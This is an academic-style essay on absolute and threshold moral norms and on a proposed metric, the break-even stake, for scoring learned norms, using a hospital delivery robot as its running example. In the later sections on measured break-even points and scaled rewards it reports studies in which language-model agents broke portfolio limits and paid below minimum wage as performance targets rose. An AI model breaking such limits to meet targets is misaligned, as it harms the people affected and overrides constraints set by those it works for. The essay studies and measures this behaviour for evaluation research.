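Deontological theories judge an act by whether it conforms to moral norms, not only by its results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates their appeal with a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy person for his organs. If only results count, and these deaths are the only relevant results, the surgeon should kill him. An absolutist holds that the surgeon may not kill him, however many patients the organs would save.

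Another argument for absolute priority is that small benefits should not add up to a justification for grave harm. B's robot won't enter the ward to save 10 points on one load of linen, but it will if its cart holds 101 loads, because it then gains 1,010 points. If entering could give an isolated patient a fatal infection, it is hard to see why more linen should make it acceptable. Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) uses the similar example that nobody should have to die for other people's trivial pleasures, no matter how many would benefit.

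The formal version of this idea is a lexicographic ordering, which ranks options as a dictionary ranks words, by the first letter and then by the second. Give each option a pair (x, y), where x is −1 if the option breaks the norm and 0 if it does not, and y is the task reward. Then (x₁, y₁) ranks at least as high as (x₂, y₂) if

x₁ > x₂, or x₁ = x₂ and y₁ ≥ y₂.

Task reward matters only when comparing options that do equally well on the norm. As long as every outcome is certain, a single score can reproduce this ranking. For example, if x is 0 for compliance and −1 for a violation, and y is the task reward, then 2x + y/(1 + |y|) is above −1 for every compliant option and below −1 for every violation.

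With chance involved, x becomes −p, where p is the probability of a violation, and no single real number per option can reproduce the ranking. Suppose some function u did. For each p, u would be higher for a task reward of 1 than for a task reward of 0, and the gap between the two values would contain a rational number. The gaps for different values of p cannot overlap, because any option with a lower p ranks above every option with a higher one. Each p would therefore need its own rational number, but there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than rational numbers.

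A finite penalty must therefore depart from the lexicographic ranking wherever the gain is large enough compared with the difference in risk.

### Norms that give way at a threshold

Nozick used the term "moral catastrophes" for cases in which obeying a norm leads to disaster. The usual example is a hidden nuclear device that will kill many people unless someone tortures an innocent person. Kant accepted such results, endorsing the saying that justice should be done though the world perish. Threshold deontologists hold that a norm applies until the consequences of obeying it become dire enough. They might forbid torturing an innocent person to save two lives but permit it to save a thousand.

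The threshold may be the same for every norm, or it may rise with the seriousness of the wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts stepping on a snail with stepping on a baby. The hospital could likewise set a lower threshold for entering the ward when it is empty than when a patient with a weak immune system is inside.

The main objection is that any threshold seems arbitrary. If saving a thousand lives justifies torture, it is unclear why saving nine hundred does not. According to Moore's *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), the legal philosopher Larry Alexander regards thresholds as foreign to deontology, added by deontologists to try to escape counterexamples. Alexander also points to an odd implication just below the threshold. If the number of people in danger is one short, it may be permissible to pull one more person into danger, because killing an innocent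 person to save everyone else would then be permitted.

The hospital robot could do something similar with linen. Suppose the shortcut would gain it 490 points and the threshold is 500. The robot can raise the gain to 510 by adding a 20-point parcel to its cart. If only consequences count above the threshold, it is then allowed to enter and keeps all 510 points. A robot with a penalty of 500 would gain only 10 points by doing the same.

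However, a threshold of 500 and a penalty of 500 lead to the same choice when the robot enters only once and the results are certain. The choices can differ when a delivery requires more than one entry. If the gain is 900 points and the robot must enter twice, a robot using penalties goes round because they total 1,000, while a robot following the threshold norm may go in. Philosophers disagree about how an agent should reason once it has passed the threshold, so this difference depends on which version the evaluator adopts. Some argue that a threshold that rises with the size of the wrong is equivalent to a theory that weighs consequences but gives the agent's own wrongs extra weight. A penalty learner can therefore approximate a threshold norm without representing a threshold.

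### The objection from risk

The swinging door in the corridor beside the ward also raises a problem for absolutists. They have to say what an agent should do when an act might break an absolute norm but probably won't. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers and finds a difficulty with each:

- If the norm rules out every act with any chance of violating it, almost nothing is permissible. Driving a friend to the airport carries some risk of killing a pedestrian, and a robot that leaves its charging dock might end up in the ward.
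- If the norm rules out only acts that are certain to violate it, it almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain.
- If the norm rules out acts whose chance of violation exceeds some limit, it can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both.

Jackson and Smith, in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, illustrate the last difficulty with two skiers. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier responsible. The agent may kill a skier who does this deliberately but must never kill one who does so unknowingly.

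Suppose the limit is 1% and each skier has an independent 0.8% chance of being innocent. Shooting either skier is within the limit. The chance that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − 0.992² ≈ 1.6%,

so shooting both is not. The agent may shoot each skier but may not shoot the pair. Judging each shot separately doesn't help much, because a good enough marksman might hit both skiers with one bullet. That single act would exceed the limit, although two bullets with the same results would not.

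The robot has the same problem if it runs a 0.8% risk each time it passes the swinging door. A 1% limit would allow two deliveries that pass the door once each, but not one delivery that passes it twice. The hospital would also have to justify choosing 1% over 0.5% or 2%. Lazar, in *In dubious battle*, considers a limit modelled on the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, and rejects it for the ethics of killing.

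### Replies to the objection

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch answer Jackson and Smith by applying the limit to each person separately, so the agent may shoot both skiers because neither faces more than a 0.8% risk of wrongful death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains that the problem returns when both acts endanger the same person. If the robot passes one isolated patient's door twice, that patient's risk is 1.6%.

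Huemer has a more serious objection. Suppose the limit on risk per person is 10%, and a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by destroying one of ten cities chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. The rule forbids the shot because it exceeds the limit, but permits destroying a city, which is certain to kill a million people, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk.

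An absolutist might instead apply the limit to everything the agent does over time. The two trips past the door would then count together, along with every other trip. With a limit of 1% and a risk of 0.001% per delivery, the robot would exceed the limit on its 1,006th delivery, after about three weeks at 50 deliveries a day. Huemer makes the same point about criminal courts, which could hardly convict anyone if the risks of wrongful conviction accumulated across trials. It is also unclear whose acts should count. If all the hospital's robots share one limit, a new robot may be unable to make any deliveries because of what the others have done, but if each has its own, the hospital can reset the total by buying another robot.

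The norm could also apply only to what an agent intends. The doctrine of double effect forbids intending a harm such as the death of an innocent person, but sometimes allows an act that causes the harm as a side effect. Similarly, a hard constraint on the robot's moves does not cover accidental pushes from the swinging door, so zero tolerance is workable in that case. But as Huemer argues, an agent can also be uncertain about the thing it intends to act on. If the robot's map might be out of date, a room it means to enter may have a 1% chance of belonging to the ward, and the norm again needs a rule for risk.

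Other replies change the theory of choice. An agent that applies the lexicographic ordering to risky options first minimises the probability of a violation and considers task reward only to break ties. Nangue Tasse and colleagues define a safe policy with the same priority. The robot would then let the bleeding patient die to reduce the risk of entering the ward from 0.0011% to 0.0010%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this approach implausibly fanatical.

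Lee-Stronach avoids that result by combining lexicographic priority with a rule for ignoring sufficiently small probabilities. Barrington (2022) also notes in *Deontological decision theory* that ignoring small chances of wrongdoing allows absolutist theories to give usable guidance. But if the robot ignores any risk below 1%, it will ignore the risk from the door on each of two single trips but not on a double trip. The proposal still needs a principled way to decide what counts as one choice.

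The remaining approach uses ordinary finite utilities but caps the value of good results. If saving lives can never be worth more than 100 points, and killing an innocent person loses 1,000, then no number of lives saved can justify a killing that is certain to happen. The agent may still run a risk of up to 10% of killing someone innocent if enough lives depend on it. Trips past the door also cause no paradox, because each one adds its own expected loss.

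On this view, B's penalty of 1,000 points could accurately represent an absolute norm, provided that no delivery can be worth more than 100 points. But capping the value of benefits leads to strange choices when the benefits are large. Suppose the value of saving n lives is 100n/(n + 1) points, which approaches 100 but never reaches it. The agent then prefers saving 99 people for certain, which is worth 99 points, to a 98% chance of saving a million, which is worth just under 98.

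Huemer would replace absolute norms with a finite weight for each violation, scaled by its probability, so that a large enough benefit can outweigh it. He doubts that any evidence favours absolutism over this moderate view. His argument is convincing for norms that cover accidental violations. It is weaker against a rule that forbids only deliberate entry into a ward whose location the robot knows, since such a rule rarely involves risk. Finite weights also bring back the problem with the linen, because enough small benefits can again justify a serious wrong.

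### How people treat norms of this kind

Psychologists have studied whether people regard norms as absolute. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) examined values that people say they would not trade for anything else, especially money. In their questionnaires, people who resisted a trade-off also tended to care less about the amount of harm and to feel angry at the idea of the trade. This pattern resembles an absolute norm, but it is based on what people say about hypothetical trades.

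In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock and colleagues (2000) asked people to judge a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a sick child and spending the money on the hospital's other needs. People thought less of him if he deliberated for a long time, even if he then saved the child. When he had to choose which of two children to save, people thought better of him for deliberating for a long time. Tetlock and colleagues call a choice between a life and money a "taboo" trade-off, which a decent person should hardly consider, and a choice between two lives a "tragic" one.

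The ward norm may combine both attitudes. A nurse who says that no gain could justify a shortcut may be thinking of time or money, not another patient's life. Her norm would then forbid a shortcut for any amount of linen, but a delivery of blood might justify one. A single scale of task reward can't express this, because on such a scale enough linen is always worth as much as one delivery of blood. A lexicographic ordering can express it if both patients' lives belong to the first component and the linen to the second.

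Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied a far less serious norm, the rule against cutting in line. They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about a line at a deli, an airport or a bathroom, and judged whether people could go ahead without waiting. The 25 scenarios included a customer who had dropped his spoon, a diabetic who urgently needed sugar, and travellers whose flights left in 20 minutes or in three hours.

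Participants could answer only yes or no, but the share who accepted line-cutting varied gradually across the scenarios. This fits neither a simple rule against cutting, which would have produced low acceptance everywhere, nor a rule with one exception for people who don't want the main service, which would have divided the scenarios into two clear groups.

These results don't show that each participant had a graded norm. If 60% accept a case, the participants may all be weighing costs and benefits, or they may hold firm rules with different exceptions. The groups were also fairly small. If the 301 participants were divided evenly among the three settings, a share of 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

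The study offers better evidence about the reasons for exceptions. Participants rated how much cutting would help or harm the line-cutter, the people waiting and the line as a whole. They also rated what would happen if everyone in the same situation cut in line, and this rating was the most strongly related to their judgements. Half the participants gave their ratings before judging whether cutting was acceptable and half afterwards, but the order made no detectable difference in any scenario.

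Gain to the rule-breaker is unlikely to explain every exception. Awad and colleagues suggest that a customer may usually skip the line for tap water but not for a soda, even if both delay the others equally. They also give the example of taking coffee from a colleague who would agree to it, where the exception depends on the owner's consent, not the coffee's value. A penalty learner that considers only gain and loss would miss this exception, as would a learner that returns "never". The norm could still be absolute if its exceptions were part of the rule, as in "never take a colleague's coffee unless they would agree to it".

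### What a threshold changes in the score

If the true norm has a threshold of 500 points, A's robot wrongly refuses gains above that, B's wrongly refuses gains between 500 and 1,000, and C's wrongly accepts gains between 15 and 500. As before, assume the shortcut is worth 10 points in 99% of deliveries, 50 in 0.9% and 2,000 in 0.1%. A's robot then makes the wrong choice in 0.1% of deliveries, C's in 0.9%, and B's in none.

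An ordinary violation rate would hide this by counting B's entry with the blood as a breach and giving A a perfect record, because it does not count refusals that the norm did not require. A gate would have the same flaw, since it gives no credit for the delivery that saved the patient. To score the learners against a threshold norm, the evaluator has to mark in advance which test deliveries permit entry.

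Counting wrong choices also treats very different mistakes as equal. A's one error leaves a patient to die, while each of C's nine errors exposes the ward to infection to gain 50 points. Both are errors under the threshold norm, but it doesn't specify how many needless entries are as bad as one fatal refusal.

When researchers train the experts under a hard limit, an absolute prohibition is correct by construction, no matter how large the gain from breaking it. This is a fair test of whether a learner can recover the limit, but not of how it would handle a norm with exceptions, such as the one in Glazier and colleagues' example of emergency driving.

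A test with exceptions should also include large gains that do not justify a violation. B's robot is right to enter with the blood if the hospital allows entry to save a life, but it would also enter to deliver linen worth 2,000 points. If every high-stakes delivery in the test carried blood, B would appear to have learned the hospital's exception when it had learned only a penalty that any large enough gain can outweigh.

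## How could one metric treat both kinds of output fairly?

Whatever form a learned norm takes, a robot that follows it goes round the ward at some gains and may enter at others. An evaluator can therefore compare a formula with a number of points by measuring the gain at which each robot's choice changes, and checking that gain against what the true norm requires. She would proceed in four steps:

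1. Declare the type of the true norm, such as a prohibition or a penalty of a stated size.
2. Declare the range of stakes that matters.
3. Find each learner's break-even stake by scaling up the task reward and planning again, with a bisection search for the point where violations begin.
4. Report compliance across the range beside the task return.

This metric is only a proposal. Researchers have already defined the types of norm, proved the result that makes the search work, measured break-even points in language models and tested agents under rising pressure. Combining these parts into one score is new, and so are the scores it gives the hospital's three learners.

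The evaluator first decides what counts as an error. Only violations are errors under a prohibition, but under a penalty, a refusal is also an error when the gain exceeds the penalty. An agent with a budget has no break-even stake, so the evaluator should compare its average cost with the limit.

### Scaling the reward

Let r be a policy's expected task reward and n its expected number of violations. If the evaluator multiplies the task reward by k and leaves the learned penalty λ alone, the robot maximises kr − λn. Suppose policy 1 is optimal at scale k₁ and policy 2 at a larger scale k₂. Each does at least as well as the other at its own scale:

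k₁r₁ − λn₁ ≥ k₁r₂ − λn₂

k₂r₂ − λn₂ ≥ k₂r₁ − λn₁

Adding the two lines gives (k₂ − k₁)(r₂ − r₁) ≥ 0, so policy 2 earns at least as much unscaled task reward. The first line then gives λ(n₂ − n₁) ≥ k₁(r₂ − r₁) ≥ 0, so policy 2 also breaks the norm at least as often. An exact optimiser's violations therefore never decrease as the stakes grow.

*Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) proves the matching result for a sensor that is penalised for every transmission. As the penalty increases, the optimal policy's transmission rate falls in steps and never rises. The result also applies to the hospital because multiplying the reward by k has the same effect on an exact optimiser's choices as dividing the penalty by k.

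The evaluator can therefore start at the declared maximum. If the robot complies there, it complies at every lower gain and she can stop. Otherwise she tries a lower gain within the range and keeps the part where the robot switches between complying and violating. Suppose the range runs from 10 to 5,000 points, and she always tries the geometric mean of the two ends. C's robot enters the ward at gains of 5,000, 224, 47 and 22 points but goes round at 14.7, so its break-even stake is between 14.7 and 22. Ten tests after the first would narrow the range to within 1%.

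A's robot goes round even at a stake of 5,000 points, so the measurement shows only that its break-even stake is above 5,000. Showing that the break-even stake is infinite requires inspecting the program.

The break-even stake depends on the environment. B's penalty gives a break-even stake of 1,000 points when one move leads straight into the ward, but only 10 in the corridor where a swinging door pushes the robot in 1% of the time. A delivery may also offer several separate opportunities for violations. If one shortcut gains 10 points and another gains 4, C's robot takes the first when k passes 1.5 and the second when k passes 3.75. The evaluator should then report every threshold, including the lowest.

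### Break-even points that researchers have measured

The closest published measurement concerns convenience rather than norms. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to act as a user's assistant and to accept or refuse money for an inconvenience, such as an hour's wait. They offered between €0.10 and €1,000 in 100 logarithmic steps and asked each question five times. They then fitted a logistic curve to the answers, defined the model's price as the amount it would accept half the time, and estimated the error from 2,000 random resamples.

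The price of an hour's wait ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mixtral 8x22B refused every payment for an electric shock at half the user's pain tolerance, so Cedro and colleagues listed its price as above €1,000 but counted it as exactly €1,000 in their averages. Mixtral's average over four inconveniences was €252.72, almost all of it from that one entry. If the offers had gone up to €10,000 and Mixtral had still refused, the same calculation would have given about €2,500. An evaluator should record "above the maximum" separately and leave it out of averages.

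*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) varied the penalty instead of the gain. Models played for points in a game where the highest-scoring option could come with a stated amount of pain, or another option could come with a stated amount of pleasure. Four models stopped maximising points in at least one of these trade-offs once the intensity passed a threshold. LLaMa 3.1-405b responded more gradually, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 put avoiding pain first at every intensity. The behaviour of those last two models resembles a prohibition, but the game tested it only against the points at stake.

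Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, raised the pressure on language-model agents over 30 periods of simulated economic work. The agents' performance target became harder every ten periods, while a matched control kept the first target throughout. The study's pressure coefficient is

(1 − violation rate with rising targets) / (1 − violation rate with a fixed target).

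A value below 1 means rising targets reduced compliance. One task limited how much of a portfolio the agent could put into a single asset. All eight models complied for the first ten periods. The target then rose beyond what any permitted trade could achieve, and the average violation rate jumped to 87.5%. The controls never broke the limit.

In a second task, the final target for wage costs was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. Three models never paid less than the minimum. Qwen3-Max paid less in all of the last ten periods, but its coefficient was still 0.667 because its 20 earlier, compliant periods counted equally. A schedule with only the hardest target might have given it zero. Ling and colleagues also report violation rates for each phase, which avoids this problem. The test has only three targets, though, so it can show only which two a change in behaviour falls between.

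### Scores for A, B and C

If the true norm is a prohibition, the result depends on the declared maximum:

| Largest gain in the range | A: never enter | B: penalty of 1,000 | C: penalty of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | complies throughout | complies throughout | complies throughout |
| 100 | complies throughout | complies throughout | fails above 15 |
| 5,000 | complies throughout | fails above 1,000 | fails above 15 |

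Percentages for the last row would depend on how the evaluator measures the range. Between 10 and 5,000 points, B's robot complies across 20% of the range if every point counts equally and across 74% if every doubling does. For a prohibition, the evaluator can avoid that choice by reporting pass or fail together with the break-even stake.

The task return has to appear beside the verdict because a robot that never leaves its dock also complies throughout. When Lindner and colleagues test learned constraints on new rewards, they divide each return by that of the best safe policy, so a result above 1 implies a violation. Suppose an ordinary delivery earns 40 points by the permitted route and 50 through the ward. If all rewards are multiplied by five, C's robot goes through the ward and earns 250 points against a permitted best of 200, a ratio of 1.25. A's robot has a ratio of 1 at every scale,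 and the robot in its dock has a ratio of 0.

If the true norm is instead a penalty of 500, the robots err at the same gains as under the threshold of 500 (C's between 15 and 500 points, B's between 500 and 1,000, A's above 500), but each error now has a definite size. At a gain of 2,000, A's robot gives up 1,500 points, and its loss grows without limit as the gain increases.

Research on agents with several objectives offers two ways to summarise such losses. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes the expected utility metric, which averages performance over a distribution of users' priorities, and maximal utility loss, which takes the worst case. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) reports both when comparing algorithms. Replacing priorities with gains gives the following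 losses, in points per delivery, for a true penalty of 500:

| Measure of loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loss for gains from 10 to 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 485 |
| Average, every point of gain counting equally | 2,029 | 25 | 24 |
| Average, every doubling counting equally | 539 | 25 | 204 |
| Average for the hospital's mix of deliveries | 1.5 | 0 | 4.05 |

The hospital's mix is the earlier one, with gains of 10 points in 99% of deliveries, 50 in 0.9% and 2,000 in 0.1%. C has the smallest loss in the first two rows and the largest in the last. The *Practical Guide* warns that the expected utility metric needs a good prior distribution, and C's ranking in the table depends on that distribution. If the evaluator knows the real mix of deliveries, she should use it. If she doesn't, the ranges of gains in which each robot errs are more informative than any average.

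Neither summary works when the true norm is a prohibition, because a violation then has no finite loss. The worst-case guarantee of Skalse and colleagues doesn't solve this problem. It covers all the policies an agent might adopt under one true reward, but changing the scale of the task reward creates a new pair of reward functions to compare.

### The bounded scale as a claim about stakes

An evaluator who wants a single number can return to the bounded scale, which scores a penalty p as p/(p + s) and "never" as 1. The gaps between the learners' scores again depend on s, which is k in the earlier table.

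The constant s is the median future gain if the probability that a gain is below g is g/(g + s). A robot with penalty p goes round whenever the gain is below p, so its score, p/(p + s), is the share of deliveries in which it would comply under that distribution. Setting s to 1 assumes that about 6% of gains are above 15 points, while setting it to 100 assumes that 87% are.

The same is true of any scale that rises smoothly from 0 for no penalty to 1 for a prohibition. Each such scale gives the compliance rate under some distribution of gains, so choosing a scale means choosing a distribution, even if the evaluator never states it. It may also be impossible to make that distribution match the real one. For example, no single value of s fits the hospital's mix of deliveries. B complies 99.9% of the time, which requires s to be about 1, while C complies 99% of the time, which requires s to be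 about 0.15.

If the true norm is a penalty of 500, the choice of s can also reverse a ranking. With s = 100, A's score differs from the true norm's by 0.17 and C's by 0.70. With s = 10,000, the differences are 0.95 and 0.05.

A measure based only on ranking does not require a choice of s. Zhang and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen forbidden transition gets a higher learned score than a randomly chosen permitted one. The scale p/(p + s) preserves the order of penalties, so the area is the same for every s. The area measures whether a learner found the norm in the right place but not how strongly the norm applies, so it cannot distinguish the hospital's three learners. They all rank entering the ward above every permitted move and get a perfect 1.

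Zhang and colleagues also compare the share of transitions that a learned constraint permits with the share that the true one permits. For a simulated hopping robot with part of its space blocked off, the learned constraint permitted 24% of transitions, while the true one permitted 45%. An evaluator could report this comparison beside the break-even stake, since an overly broad rule may produce perfect compliance however large the gain.

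### When nobody knows the highest stake

The hospital cannot list every delivery its robots will make, so any declared maximum may turn out to be too low. If the evaluator has published a break-even stake of 1,000 points for B, the hospital can still compare that figure with the value of a new kind of delivery without repeating the test.

The reward function sometimes limits how much better one course of action can be than another. If the reward per step always lies between r_min and r_max, the difference is at most (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ), which is 100 points for rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. This limit applies only while the reward function stays the same. If the hospital won't accept any limit and the true norm is a prohibition, every finite penalty fails and the evaluator can decide by inspecting the learners' outputs.

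She should declare the maximum before running the test. If she chose it afterwards, she could set it at 10 to make C tie with A, or at 20 to make C fail.

### The cost of planning again

Ten rounds of planning per learner take little compute in a small grid, but with a neural network each round may take days of training. *Value of Communication in Goal-Oriented Semantic Communications* (2025) notes that methods that combine two objectives with a fixed weight find only one trade-off per run. It introduces SPLIT, an algorithm that constructs the entire set of best trade-offs exactly from the deterministic policies at the set's corners.

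For a single break-even stake, the evaluator can use the fact that each policy's score, kr − λn, is a straight line in k. The lines of the best compliant policy and a violating one cross at

k = λn / (r_violating − r_compliant),

where n is the number of violations under the violating policy. In C's ordinary delivery this is 15/(50 − 40) = 1.5, which corresponds to a gain of 15 points. The evaluator plans once more at that scale. If no policy does better, she has found the break-even stake. Otherwise she replaces the violating policy with the better one and repeats the calculation. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation* reports that its own search for the best policy under a budget takes only a few iterations.

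Policies from earlier rounds can also speed up later rounds. The method in the 2023 paper on policy improvement reuses them whenever the weights change, and in a small treasure-hunting task this quickly brought the largest utility loss close to zero. If a stored policy that violates a norm beats the best compliant policy at some gain, the norm's break-even stake must be below that gain. If no stored policy does, the stake could still be below that gain, because an untried policy might do better.

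The search also assumes that a trained agent responds to changing weights as an exact optimiser would. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) tests this by calculating the rank correlation between the weights an agent receives and the returns it produces. It warns that expected utility can be misleadingly high when an agent could serve many preferences but doesn't follow the one it receives. An evaluator could calculate the same correlation between gains and violation rates, and use bisection only if the result is close to 1.

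### Scaled rewards and real tasks

Multiplying every reward by 200 makes delivering a cart of linen worth as much as delivering blood for an operation. No real linen delivery is that valuable, so a robot's behaviour in this test may be poor evidence of how it would act in a real emergency, where an exception to the norm may apply. Scaling tests the strength of a learned penalty, but the evaluator still needs realistic high-stakes deliveries to test whether the learner recognises exceptions.

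Some existing benchmarks could provide variation in stakes without any scaling. Li and colleagues built every NormGym test episode so that the shortest path breaks the norm, but their metrics don't show how results vary with the size of the shortcut. Comparing the path lengths of a planner that follows the norm and one that ignores it would give the number of steps a violation saves in each episode. Grouping the episodes by that number would show whether agents break the norm more often when doing so saves more steps.

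Language models have no explicit task reward to multiply, and how a test presents the gain can matter as much as its size. In single decisions, all eight models that Ling and colleagues tested refused when a user asked them to exceed the portfolio limit. When they had only a target for returns, two of them exceeded the limit in more than 90% of cases. Cedro and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B priced an hour's wait at €0.96 in English and above €1,000 in Chinese. Every model in their study rejected or undervalued money offered for no inconvenience in at least one scenario. Evaluators therefore need control cases that offer the same gain without a violation, or they may mistake a model's suspicion of a generous offer for respect for a norm.

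### Agents without a sharp break-even point

When an agent's choices are noisy, its violation rate rises gradually with the gain. Under the exponential model of choice, C's robot breaks the norm 1% of the time at a gain of 10.4 points, 50% at 15 and 99% at 19.6. The 50% point is the usual summary, but an agent with a high 50% point can still violate the norm frequently at low stakes. Suppose another robot has B's penalty of 1,000 but follows its rewards only loosely, with β = 0.005. Its 50% point is also 1,000, yet at a gain of 10 points it enters the ward in 0.7% of deliveries, about as often as C's robot does.

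For a prohibition, the evaluator should therefore also report the gain at which violations reach a low rate, such as 1%. Ruling out a rate above 1% at a single gain takes about 300 trials without a violation, many more than the five per question that Cedro and colleagues used. She must also state how she raised the stakes. Multiplying the reward and dividing the penalty have the same effect on an exact optimiser, but larger rewards also make a noisy agent's choices more consistent.

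Violations may not increase steadily with the gain. Some of Cedro and colleagues' models tended to refuse offers of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 while accepting amounts on either side. A bisection search that tried €100 would then continue in the wrong half of the range.

The response to penalties may be irregular too. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) sets up a purchasing decision in which suppliers without an environmental certificate beat certified ones on price, quality and delivery. It also tests whether adding a small, weakly enforced fine to an order makes models less likely to obey, an effect that economists have reported in people. For language models, testing a grid of gains with repeated trials at each is therefore safer than bisection, and the evaluator should publish the whole curve.

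### Norms that conflict

A second norm can make a finite penalty look like a prohibition. Suppose B has also learned a penalty of 400 points for opening a fire door, and using the door saves as much as entering the ward. B's robot starts using the door when the gain passes 400 points. It never enters the ward, even at a gain of 5,000, because the door's penalty is 600 points lower. The evaluator would record no ward violations at any gain, just as for A. If she locked the fire door during the test, she would find the break-even stake of 1,000.

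Each of Ling and colleagues' cases protects a single constraint, which keeps the measurements separate but doesn't show which norm an agent will break when two conflict. To find out, the evaluator needs deliveries in which every course of action breaks a norm, and a true standard that ranks the norms or sets how much of one violation equals another. If the standard contains two prohibitions but doesn't rank them, a delivery that forces a choice between them has no correct answer, and she should leave it out of the score.
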